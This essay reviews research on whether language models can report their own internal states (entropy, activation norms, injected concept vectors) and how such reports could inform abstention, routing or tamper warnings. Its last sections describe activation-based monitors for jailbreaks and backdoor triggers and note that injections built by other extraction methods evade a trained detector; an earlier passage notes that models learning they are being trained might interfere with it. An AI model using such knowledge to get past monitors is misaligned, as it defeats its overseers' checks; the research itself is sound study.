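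Tests of dropout reports could use the same idea by including a garbled sentence with no dropout applied. This would show whether a model that says a sentence was disturbed is responding to its activations or to bad writing.

### Whether a gauge has to represent what it measures

Passing the three-way test would not be enough for Singh and colleagues, who also require a second-order process. They compare this to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A simple detector of large norms does not obtain such descriptions, though its reports could still be reliable.

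Suppose the norms at one layer are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and such a detector outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the norm is above 80. It will fire for about 2.3% of unaltered activations. If someone injects a vector as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the result is 41% longer, so the detector fires whenever the original norm was above about 57, which is 63% of the time. Its d′ is about 2.3, better than most results for language models in this field.

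If the injected vector instead lies at 120 degrees to the activation, the length does not change. The rule still fires 2.3% of the time, and its d′ is 0. The rule would also fire at the first token of every conversation in a model whose norm is always enormous there.

To find out what a detector responds to, Singh and colleagues suggest testing it on a high norm without an intervention and on an intervention without a high norm. They also suggest checking whether the rest of the network uses the signal as information about its own processing, for instance by hedging its answers when the signal is strong. Either result would be evidence of self-monitoring, though they don't regard either as proof.

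Someone who only wants accurate reports can ignore the second-order requirement, but still needs to know what the reports measure. The rule measures length, so it supports the report "this activation is unusually long" but not "someone altered my activations." The second report will be right as long as alterations lengthen the vectors, and will fail without warning when they don't. Tests therefore need to cover the conditions in which people will use the report, including those where the quantity changes without its usual side effects or the side effects occur without the change.

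## Training a model to report its internal quantities, and checking the result

Most of the models in these tests had not been trained to report on themselves. Such training would be easy to set up for entropy, norms and dropout, because a developer can log the true value at millions of tokens and train the model to state it. Ferrara's fine-tuned copy of Qwen learned to report one kind of alteration without error, which shows that such training can work in at least one narrow case. But training also gives a model new ways to report correctly without detecting the quantity itself. For instance, it may learn which topics tend to produce high entropy and base its reports on the topic instead of its activations.

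### Questions with known answers

Perez and Long proposed this kind of training in 2023, as preparation for asking models about states such as pain. Their first group of training questions is about capabilities and includes questions on uncertainty, such as whether the model knows the answer to a question and how much it would wager that its last prediction was correct. The wager question is the closest to entropy, although it is about correctness. The second group is about internal processes, and covers whether the model has a neuron for a certain feature, what a given neuron does, and which training text most influenced an answer.

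Neither group includes questions about how developers trained the model, such as whether they used dropout. "Training setup" appears only in the discussion, as a concept a model might learn to apply to itself. Perez's earlier blog post, *A Test for Language Model Consciousness*, suggested asking about the number of layers and the type of activation function. A model could memorise those facts, because they are the same in every conversation. Entropy and norms change at every token, so memorising a value would not help.

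Perez and Long hoped that a model trained to answer some kinds of questions about itself would be able to answer others. Researchers would train it on questions about uncertainty and task performance, then test it on categories left out of that training, such as what it represents internally and what influenced its answer. Success would give some reason to trust its answers about desire or pain. For the quantities in a log, the equivalent would be to train a model to report entropy and test it on norms. In a reply to a comment on the blog post, Perez said he expected models to be poor at reporting their activations, but would find his test most compelling if they could do it.

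In their proposal, Perez and Long also recommend leaving out questions that would improve a model's understanding of its own training process, because a model that learns about the process might interfere with it. Whether dropout is on is one such question. Teaching a model to answer it would give the model a stronger clue that it is being trained, which is what concerns LawZero's researchers. The risk is much smaller when a model is taught to report entropy.

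### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter, without letting it write the answer. Before training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common value. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on datasets it had not trained on rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

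"Looking Inward" tested for privileged access by training GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama 3.1 70B that Llama had been trained on. GPT-4o then predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly 48.5% of the time. Llama was also worse at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%) than GPT-4o was at predicting itself, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results.

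Another of their results is more relevant to entropy. The model's predictions came to reflect its less likely answers, even though the training examples contained only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfectly calibrated prediction of the second letter would give "a" a probability of 70% and "e" 30%. On a task of this kind, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. The equivalent training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. Information about the whole distribution can therefore affect an answer. This is still some way from a report of entropy, because the spread shows up in the probabilities of many possible replies, not in any single reply.

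Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with some layers working out what the model would write and later layers extracting the property. This would explain why the models failed on properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review, since they could not simulate a long answer in a single forward pass. A next-token distribution gives the model much less to simulate, but it would still need enough layers afterwards to summarise the distribution's spread.

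Llama's advantage over other models also disappeared on the more practical question of whether it would give in to pressure from a user, such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Putting numbers on a decision

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each with one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option with the higher score:

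score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here w is a weight and a is the option's value on an attribute, such as ceiling height. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices per character without giving them the weights. The researchers then used new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned, and in separate conversations asked the model to state those weights.

The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not seen the choices, gave weights with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. The researchers then trained each model to state the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. GPT-4o's stated weights now accounted for about 55% of the variation in its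 learned weights, up from about 29%.

A weight is a lasting tendency, though, so fine-tuning could have created both the weight and a stored description of it at the same time. The model might have learned to choose flats with high ceilings and, separately, that Macbeth likes high ceilings. That would be a causal bypass, which Morris and Plunkett, two of the study's co-authors, later warned about. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected. A stored description could not track entropy, which changes from token to token, but a stored rule might approximate it fairly well. For example, the rule "surnames are uncertain and the second half of a word is not" would be right much of the time.

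### Explaining its own features

Training can also target the internal processes on Perez and Long's list. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer model to describe what activates a feature, which is a direction in a model's activations that responds to a recognisable kind of input, such as city names. They took the feature's vector from Llama-3.1-8B and inserted it into the explainer's input in place of a word. They expected a model to explain itself better than any other model could.

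The table shows the explainers' scores out of 100 on features they were not trained on, and on complete activations, which none of them were trained to describe. A judge model scored each feature description by comparing it with a reference. The score for complete activations measures how well the description predicts which words produce a strong response.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Complete activations |
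|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

In Li and colleagues' table, two close relatives of the model being explained did as well as the model itself on new features, and one of them also matched it on complete activations. A much larger model with less similar activations did worse. Similar activations seem to be what helps, as Li and colleagues also point out. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that models are better explained by fine-tuned versions of themselves than by other models.

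The model had a clearer lead in two other tasks. Qwen3-8B predicted exactly how replacing one of its activations would change its output 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. For predicting the effect of removing a hint from a question, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% and 8.9% on the two tasks. But Llama was the only other model in this comparison, and it comes from a different family, so a close relative of Qwen might have done just as well.

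The feature experiment also leaves out the hardest part of a self-report, because the researchers give the model the vector and it does not have to find anything in its own running computation. The model being explained is a frozen original, separate from the copy that does the explaining. This design would be pointless for activation norms, because anyone who has the vector can compute its length.

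### Labels that go out of date

Training a model to report its entropy will probably change its entropy. Labels that the developer logged before training may therefore be wrong by the end, and a model that learned them perfectly would report the entropy it had before training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's explanations can follow its current behaviour even when the labels do not. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to state whether and how its answer would change without the hint. All the labels came from the model as it was before training. To limit changes in its behaviour, they minimised

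−log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The first term is the surprisal of the labelled explanation e, given the question q. In the second term, KL measures how far the model's distribution over answers, p, has moved from the original, p₀, and λ is the weight on this term.

The model's behaviour still changed a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model favoured the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% when judging people's conduct in personal disputes, and 63% when predicting whether it would refuse a request. When λ was zero, behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

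Guo and colleagues also looked for a causal link by copying activations from one prompt into another and measuring the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. Across layers and tokens, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ at zero. This suggests that the explanation reuses some of the computation that produces the answer, as one would want from a grounded report.

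It is less clear how accurate the labels have to be. In one experiment, the researchers regenerated the labels at every training step and deliberately made some wrong. The explanations followed current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were right, but accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. In another, they took every label from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose labels matched the original Qwen's only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. These results are hard to reconcile unless random errors do more damage than another model's consistent ones.

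For entropy, the KL penalty would act directly on the distribution whose entropy the model reports, so it should help keep old labels valid. A developer has little reason to rely on this, however, because recomputing the entropy takes one forward pass over the text, which is far less compute than regenerating explanations of behaviour.

### Practice at finding an injection

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained three small Llama models to report a temporary change in their activations. They injected a concept vector into the activations for one of ten sentences and trained the models to give that sentence's number. The table shows accuracy averaged over many layers and injection strengths. Guessing would score 10%.

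| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Before training, the two larger models already scored 100% at their best injection layer and strength, so training widened the range of conditions in which they succeeded. The smallest model had not scored above 15.4% in any condition, and training gave it an ability it had not seemed to have. Varying the injection layer across training examples helped. When every example used layer 3, the smallest model averaged only 28.2%.

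The type of vector mattered even more. In tests on concept vectors, training with random vectors raised the smallest model's average to only 14.9% and did not help the other two, so training on one kind of disturbance hardly carried over to another. Ferrara's copy of Qwen did generalise from random vectors to new random vectors, but those were more similar to its training examples. A model that learned to report injected concepts might therefore be no better at reporting dropout.

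The training also didn't teach the models to tell whether a thought had been injected. Every example included an injection and began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected one. The models learned to say where the injection was, and the experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

### One gauge or general access

A model could learn to report its entropy through a single connection between a pattern in its middle layers and a few words. That connection would be useful, but it wouldn't help the model report activation norms. A model with general access could report many internal quantities on request, including some it had never been trained to report. Testing a trained model on something it wasn't trained on is the obvious way to distinguish these two cases, and several of these studies did so.

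| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of the model's short answers | A benchmark of wider self-knowledge | Better on one similar task, no consistent gain on the others |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights added by fine-tuning | Preferences the model already had | Better |
| Li and colleagues | Single features | The difference between two activations | 32.0, compared with 18.5 for the most similar training feature |
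| Guo and colleagues | Effects of hints on exam questions | Effects of hints on nonsense questions | 90.5% where the model had learned answers, 79.8% on new questions |
| Hahami and colleagues, smallest model | Which sentence received an injection | Which of two injections was stronger | 52.2%, up from 30.2%, with chance at 50% |

Hahami and colleagues take the last result as a sign that the model learned a general way of reading disturbances in its activations. But the average of 52.2% is close to chance, and the rise looks large only because the starting score was so low. That low score is strange because the researchers tested each pair of sentences both ways round, and even a model that always named the same sentence would have scored exactly 50%. Either the untrained model tended to choose the weaker injection or something went wrong with the scoring in some conditions. The best condition,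 where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, provides better evidence. The skill seems to have transferred at some layers and injection strengths but not at others.

A LessWrong post about training on data from a system called CHIVE reports broader transfer. The researchers trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, and to propose causes for what they did. The models then got better at predicting whether a hint had influenced their answers, on datasets not used in training. The researchers know of no earlier case in which training on causal self-explanation transferred to such a different dataset. But the training and test tasks both concern the effect of a prompt on behaviour, and a model could do well at them without being able to report any number from its activations.

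Nobody appears to have trained a model to report entropy and then asked it about norms. A fair test would also need a second copy of the model, trained to answer unrelated questions on the same numerical scale, because practice with the format alone could improve the answers. If neither copy could report norms straight away, researchers could count how many examples each needed to learn. Learning speed can show a difference that final scores don't. In Li and colleagues' experiment, with 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen, explaining the same features, reached 35% of its own.

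### Testing an entropy report from start to end

No published study appears to have run a full set of checks on a model trained to report its next-token entropy. The procedure described here combines separate controls that already exist, and its example results are invented. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* provides a standard by defining introspection as "privileged, causal self-consistency" between a model's explanations and its mechanisms or behaviour. For entropy, a report is consistent if it matches the logged value, privileged if it is more accurate than an outside observer's guess, and causal if it changes when the entropy does.

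Suppose a developer wants the model to report entropy on a scale of five levels:

| Level | Next-token entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 |
| 5 | Above 2 |

The model writes a reply, and the developer logs the entropy of every prediction at T = 1. In the next turn, the developer quotes one word from the reply and asks how uncertain the model was when it began that word. The model must answer with a single digit and no reasoning, so that it can't write out alternative answers and judge its uncertainty from how much they vary. This follows Perez and Long's advice to limit a model's opportunity to learn about itself from its own output.

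The developer trains the model on replies about some topics and keeps others, such as chemistry and travel, for testing. If the same topics appeared in both training and testing, the model could succeed by learning which kinds of chemistry terms it is usually uncertain about. The developer also recomputes the training labels as the weights change, and logs the test values from the finished model.

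If a test set has equal numbers of words at each of the five levels, a model that always gives the same answer is right 20% of the time. In ordinary use, a model that always answers "1" could be right much more often, because a chat model's entropy is usually near zero on its own replies. The developer should also publish the accuracy on a natural mix of words.

The next comparison is with observers who see only the text. One should be a model from another family and one a close relative, since Li and colleagues' results show how much that choice can matter. Both train on the same labelled examples as the model itself. A probe, trained on activations from the position where the model answers, then shows how much information was available there. Suppose the results on new topics were:

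| Source of the answer | Correct level |
|---|---|
| Constant guess | 20% |
| Observer from another family | 41% |
| Closely related observer | 48% |
| Trained model | 56% |
| Probe | 67% |

The model would score eight points higher than its closest rival, and the probe's score would show that the model was missing some of the available information. With 1,000 test words, chance alone would typically move each accuracy by about 1.6 points if the words were independent. Words from the same topic are not independent, so the developer should check that the advantage holds across most topics rather than coming from two or three.

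Even a clear advantage would not prove that the report is grounded, which matters once people use the model for something new. Morris and Plunkett argue in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that reports based on stored self-knowledge may fail in unfamiliar contexts, because training cannot cover every context in advance. Held-out topics cannot cover every context either, so a test on them could miss these failures.

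So the developer has to change the entropy without changing the text. They add a vector to a middle layer at the position where the model predicts the chosen word, log the new entropy, and make the sampler keep the original word and the rest of the reply. They then ask the same question as before. Any difference in the answer must come through the altered position's keys and values, which later positions attend to.

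To guard against a causal bypass, the developer uses many unrelated vectors. Some raise the entropy, some lower it, and some are just as long but leave it almost unchanged. The results can be fitted to

change in report = b × (change in true level) + c × (size of the disturbance)

If b is 1 and c is 0, the report tracks only entropy. Suppose one set of vectors raises the entropy from 0.2 to 1.5 nats, which moves the true level from 2 to 4, and the report rises by 1.4 levels on average. If vectors of the same length that don't change the entropy raise the report by 0.4 levels, then entropy accounts for a rise of about 1.0 level. The true level rose by 2, so b is about 0.5. Vectors that lower entropy are an especially good test, because a model that reports more uncertainty whenever something unusual happens would give a higher number when it should give a lower one.

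The developer should also run sham trials, in which the software uses a vector of zero length and so changes nothing in the model. If the model always picks its most likely digit, it will give the same answer as before unless the experiment has a fault. Rewording the question shows how much the reports vary for reasons unrelated to entropy.

If b is close to zero, the developer could add altered trials to the training data. The model could then no longer predict the right level from the text alone, so it would have to use its activations to do well. It might instead learn to recognise the particular vectors used in training, so the final test should use new vectors and other layers. Hahami and colleagues' experiment shows that training at a single layer can carry over poorly.

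### A change that no report can follow

Raising the sampling temperature should change the entropy without affecting the model's report. A temperature of 2 halves every logit after the last layer has finished. If the developer logs the entropy of the new distribution, it will be higher, but every activation in the network will be the same as before. If the sampler still picks the same word, the model's answer to a later question cannot change, just as it could not reflect a change in the last layer's entropy neurons.

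A digit that the model produces in the same pass cannot reflect the change either. Halving the logits preserves their order, so the most likely digit stays the same. If the sampler draws at random, the digit will vary more but will not be more accurate.

The developer can use this as a negative control. If the reports change, some information is leaking into the test, perhaps because the altered distribution led the sampler to choose a different word. Training could teach the model the correct levels if the software halved the logits in every conversation, because the relationship between its activations and the logged entropy would be fixed. But no amount of training could teach it to track a factor that someone changed from one question to the next without telling it.

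### After an update

All these checks test a model with one set of weights. Binder and colleagues tested what happens when the weights change. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training in self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had partly followed the change, but most were wrong.

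After each update, the developer should log the entropy of the same words again and look at the words whose level has changed. Suppose the level has changed for 200 out of 1,000 words, and the model reports the new level for 120 of them, the old level for 50 and some other level for 30. Most of its reports on these 200 words are then correct, but a quarter still describe the previous version of the model. More training with new labels might fix this.

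The developer also needs to repeat the trials with alterations inside the network, after checking that each vector still changes the entropy as it did before. An update could leave the accuracy on ordinary text at 56% even if the model had started basing its reports on rules about the text instead of on its activations. Only the altered trials would reveal that change.

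## What a deployed model could do with the reports

Suppose a model passed all these checks and reported its entropy accurately in ordinary use. The report would still help only if users or software acted differently depending on the number, for example by withholding an answer or looking it up.

### When a report changes a decision

Imagine that a system gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. If the probability of being right is q, answering is worth on average

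q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

points, which is positive only when q is above 75%. For a penalty of λ the line is at λ/(1 + λ), so it is at 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

A report of entropy helps only if it changes whether the model should answer a question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining earns 0, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. If it is right on 80% of questions, answering them all earns an average of 0.2 points per question. Now suppose it reports high entropy on a quarter of the questions, and is right on 50% of those and 90% of the rest. Declining that quarter raises the average to 0.45 points. But if it were right on 76% of the high-entropy quarter and about 81% of the rest, it should still answer everything, so the report would not improve its score even though it carries some information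 about accuracy.

Someone also has to convert the reported entropy from nats into a probability of being right, since a model can have low entropy and be wrong. A developer could do this by collecting questions with known answers and recording how often the model is right at each reported level, though the conversion would hold only for similar questions.

The threshold for answering directly changes when the model has more options. Suppose checking a source deducts 0.2 points and makes the final answer right 95% of the time. Checking is worth 4 × 0.95 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, which is better than declining, and better than answering directly when q is below 90%. A report that lowered q from 95% to 85% would therefore change the decision from answering to checking, but it would not change the decision if the only alternative were to decline. The same calculation applies to passing the question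 to a stronger model, using that model's accuracy and point deduction.

Asking the user a question helps only if the user has the missing information. When someone asks what time the bank closes, the model may be uncertain because it doesn't know which branch they mean or because it never learned the opening hours. The entropy could be the same in both cases, so the model can't decide from entropy alone whether to ask the user or look up the hours.

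### Declining without stating a number

A model can act on its uncertainty without describing it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions, each with four numbered options. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the number it chose, adjusted to match accuracy more closely. Every answer was a single digit, so uncertainty about wording could not affect the measure. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

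In the second round, each question had a fifth option for declining, and the prompt urged the model to avoid errors. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline, and it was equally likely to answer or decline when that confidence was about 77%. Confidence affected this choice about ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its subject and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant material.

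Confidence only loosely predicted whether the model declined, though. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of declining by only about 12 points, and confidence explained less than half of the variation in the model's choices. If a correct answer scored +1, a wrong answer −3 and declining 0, a scoring rule the study did not use, GPT-4o would have averaged −0.45 points per question when it had to answer and −0.10 when it could decline. That is a large improvement, but declining every question would have scored 0.

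To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. They built a vector from the difference between trials in which the model strongly preferred an answer to declining and trials in which it preferred one only weakly. The vectors they added were at most 6% of the length of the residual stream. Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, it declined 66.5% and was right on 59.2% of those it answered. When steered most strongly towards high confidence, it declined 7.0% and was right on 53.7% of those it answered.

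Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from the option of declining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that links confidence to declining. The larger figure is partly circular, because a model that gives less probability to declining will decline less. The trials used to derive the vector also differed in how probable declining was, so the vector may carry a tendency to decline as well as confidence in the answer. The experiment is good evidence that an internal state controls whether Gemma declines, but weaker evidence that this state is confidence.

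In a separate pass, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words. In all four models they analysed, the ratings helped to predict which questions the model would decline, even after controlling for the output probabilities. The ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. They cannot have caused the decisions to decline, because the models made those decisions in conversations without ratings. More likely, the ratings and the decisions both depend on a shared internal state. A probe at the last token before Gemma's answer accounted for 39% of the variation in its ratings and 58% of the variation in its probabilities.

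So the signal helped the model even though the model didn't state it. Stating the number is useful when someone other than the model has to make the decision.

### When the user sets the threshold

A doctor and a quiz player would draw the line in different places, and the model has no way of knowing where unless they tell it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting the threshold t in the prompt, with an instruction to answer only above it and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3, as in the example here.)

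Models follow such instructions unevenly. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o not to answer if its confidence was below a given threshold, it declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it still declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. The same prompt barely worked on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the most effective one. They left a Llama model out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions.

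In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models responded even less when the prompt gave a penalty for wrong answers instead of a threshold. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, the models still answered nearly everything, even when the penalty made it sensible to decline most of the time. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The results may differ from GPT-4o's because a model given a penalty has to work out the threshold itself.

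Software can do that step instead. Wang and colleagues used it to apply the formula λ/(1 + λ) to the confidence each model had stated. For penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models on the exam, by 0.31 to 0.69 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every score was still below zero, the score for declining every question, because the stated confidence was too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 points.

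A developer can also train a model to follow the threshold directly. An earlier attempt failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), by He, He and colleagues, traces the failure to how the training method scales rewards. The method samples several replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the replies are right and the penalty for a wrong reply is 3, the rewards are 1 and −3. Their average is −1 and their standard deviation is 2, so they become +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, which also become +1 and −1. The division therefore removes the difference between the penalties that should have taught the model to be more careful.

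The researchers dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where large penalties would otherwise make training unstable. When they raised the requested accuracy from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model declined about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the request, but its accuracy was still well below the requested 90%.

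They also compared this with a model trained to state its confidence, using an outside rule to filter its answers. Neither approach was clearly better. Averaged over a range of thresholds, stating a number scored higher at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214), but deciding directly scored higher at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236). All the stated numbers were multiples of 0.1, so the rule filtered answers identically at thresholds of 71% and 79%.

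Several people can use the same stated number, each applying their own threshold, whereas a model that decides directly has to run again for each of them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds this into training with a reward that averages over many possible thresholds, so the model does best by stating a number that would lead to good decisions at all of them.

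All these numbers are estimates of how likely an answer is to be right, not reports of next-token entropy. Confidence is more directly relevant to deciding whether to answer. An entropy report would be useful here only if it improved on the confidence estimate or added information that the estimate misses.

### Trying again

A system that is uncertain about an answer could also replace it with a new one, but this can lower accuracy. Suppose 60% of the answers it flags as uncertain are right, and new attempts at the same questions are right 50% of the time. Replacing the flagged answers would lower accuracy on those questions from 60% to 50%, even if the system correctly flagged the answers most likely to be wrong.

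Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, 2026) encountered this problem with three small code-writing models. They trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations near the end of a program. When the predicted entropy exceeded a threshold, the model rewrote the program, with a limit of five attempts. A second policy ignored the probe and retried until the program passed its tests, with the same limit. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks.

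| Benchmark and model | First attempt | Retry when uncertain | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama 3B | 39 | 29 | 45 |
| HumanEval, Qwen 3B | 81 | 77 | 87 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek 1.3B | 61 | 58 | 87 |
| BigCodeBench, Llama 3B | 27 | 24 | 37 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen 3B | 30 | 26 | 37 |
| BigCodeBench, DeepSeek 1.3B | 18 | 24 | 38 |

Retrying when uncertain made five of the six results worse. The individual HumanEval results are weak evidence, because that part of the study used only 31 problems and a three-point drop means one fewer problem solved. BigCodeBench, with 155 problems, shows a similar pattern.

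Rakasi and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. First, the probe's output correlated only weakly with success on HumanEval (−0.20 to −0.48), and average token entropy did no better (−0.22 to −0.42). Second, the retries used random sampling, while the first attempt had always taken the most likely token, so a retry could easily turn a correct program into a wrong one. Only the model with the lowest starting score improved, and it had the fewest correct programs to break.

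The success of the tests is less informative than it seems because they appear to be the same tests that determined the score. If so, the policy kept every correct program and got several chances to fix each wrong one, so it could hardly have done worse than the first attempt. Still, a failed test establishes that a program is wrong, while high entropy only makes an error more likely. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to decide when to run the tests. That would be worthwhile where tests are slow or expensive, but pointless where they can easily be run every time.

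### Passing the question on

Sending a flagged question to a better model avoids part of this problem, because the new answer is more likely to be right than a second attempt by the same model. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested this with models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The small model answered each question five times. If the semantic entropy of the five answers was above a threshold, a larger model answered instead, so the small model never had to describe its own uncertainty.

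In one example, a small Qwen model answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Its five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which have a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The system passed the question to the larger model, which correctly answered "B". Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in about nine out of ten model-benchmark combinations, whether the answers were right or wrong, and Mudgal concludes that token entropy is useless as a signal in models this small.

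Those two findings are hard to reconcile. A model that gives each token a probability of more than 99.9% should produce the same answer nearly every time, not four different answers in five attempts. Unless the measurements used different prompts or settings, the token entropy figure may be wrong, so the conclusion needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Routing uncertain questions to a larger model raised accuracy by an average of 22.0 points when the larger model was Phi-3.5-mini, which comes from a different family, and by 6.8 points when it came from the same family as the smaller model. The gain depended more on the quality of the larger model than on the uncertainty signal. One 360-million-parameter model gained 26 points when its uncertain questions went to Phi and 3 points when they went to a larger model from its own family. Gemma 3 1B tended to repeat the same wrong answer,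 so its semantic entropy stayed low, and routing lowered its accuracy by an average of 3 points.

These gains probably overstate the value of the signal. Some small models scored 5% or less on a two-option benchmark, where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that they often failed to answer in the required format. The larger model may have gained points just by following that format. Mudgal also did not compare these gains with those from sending every question to the larger model. Each test used only 20 to 50 questions, and Mudgal presents the results as exploratory.

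### Norms as a warning

An unusual activation norm could most plausibly serve as a warning that someone has tampered with the model or given it an abnormal input, but it doesn't indicate which answer is right. To use it as a warning, the system needs a baseline for normal activation norms and an estimate of how often it will raise a false alarm.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor built on a related quantity. At the last token of the prompt, the monitor takes the change in the activation vector from one layer to the next, subtracts the usual change, divides each entry by its usual spread and computes the length of the result. It then combines the lengths from all the layers. The usual values come from 200 ordinary examples. The monitor flagged 92% to 100% of one type of jailbreak prompt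 (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). In a separate test on backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the text, it stopped most attacks but also blocked 12% to 16% of ordinary inputs.

That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in a busy service. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains an attack, and the monitor catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 12% of everything else. It would raise about 126 false alarms for every attack it caught. A model reporting its own norms would need the same kind of baseline, and its reports would add further errors.

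A large norm also has many possible causes. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared a fine-tuned model's activations with those of its base model and flagged prompts for which the difference had an unusually large norm, using a threshold set from 5,000 ordinary conversations. Harmful requests without a backdoor trigger caused many false alarms, and sometimes produced larger differences than requests with a trigger, because safety training had changed the activations too. A user told only that the norm was high could not tell whether the cause was a backdoor trigger or safety training. The "gaslight" prompts that Singh and colleagues tested cause the same confusion in reports of injected thoughts.

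Training can make a model's warnings more reliable, but they can still miss some kinds of injection. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injected concept vectors. The best detected 95.5% of new concepts, with no false alarms when nothing was injected. Detection depended on a vector's direction rather than its length, and a trained Gemma model correctly rejected 94% of random vectors that were as long as the concept vectors. But it also missed nearly all vectors from extraction methods that gave very different directions, so an attacker who used one of those methods would probably go unnoticed.

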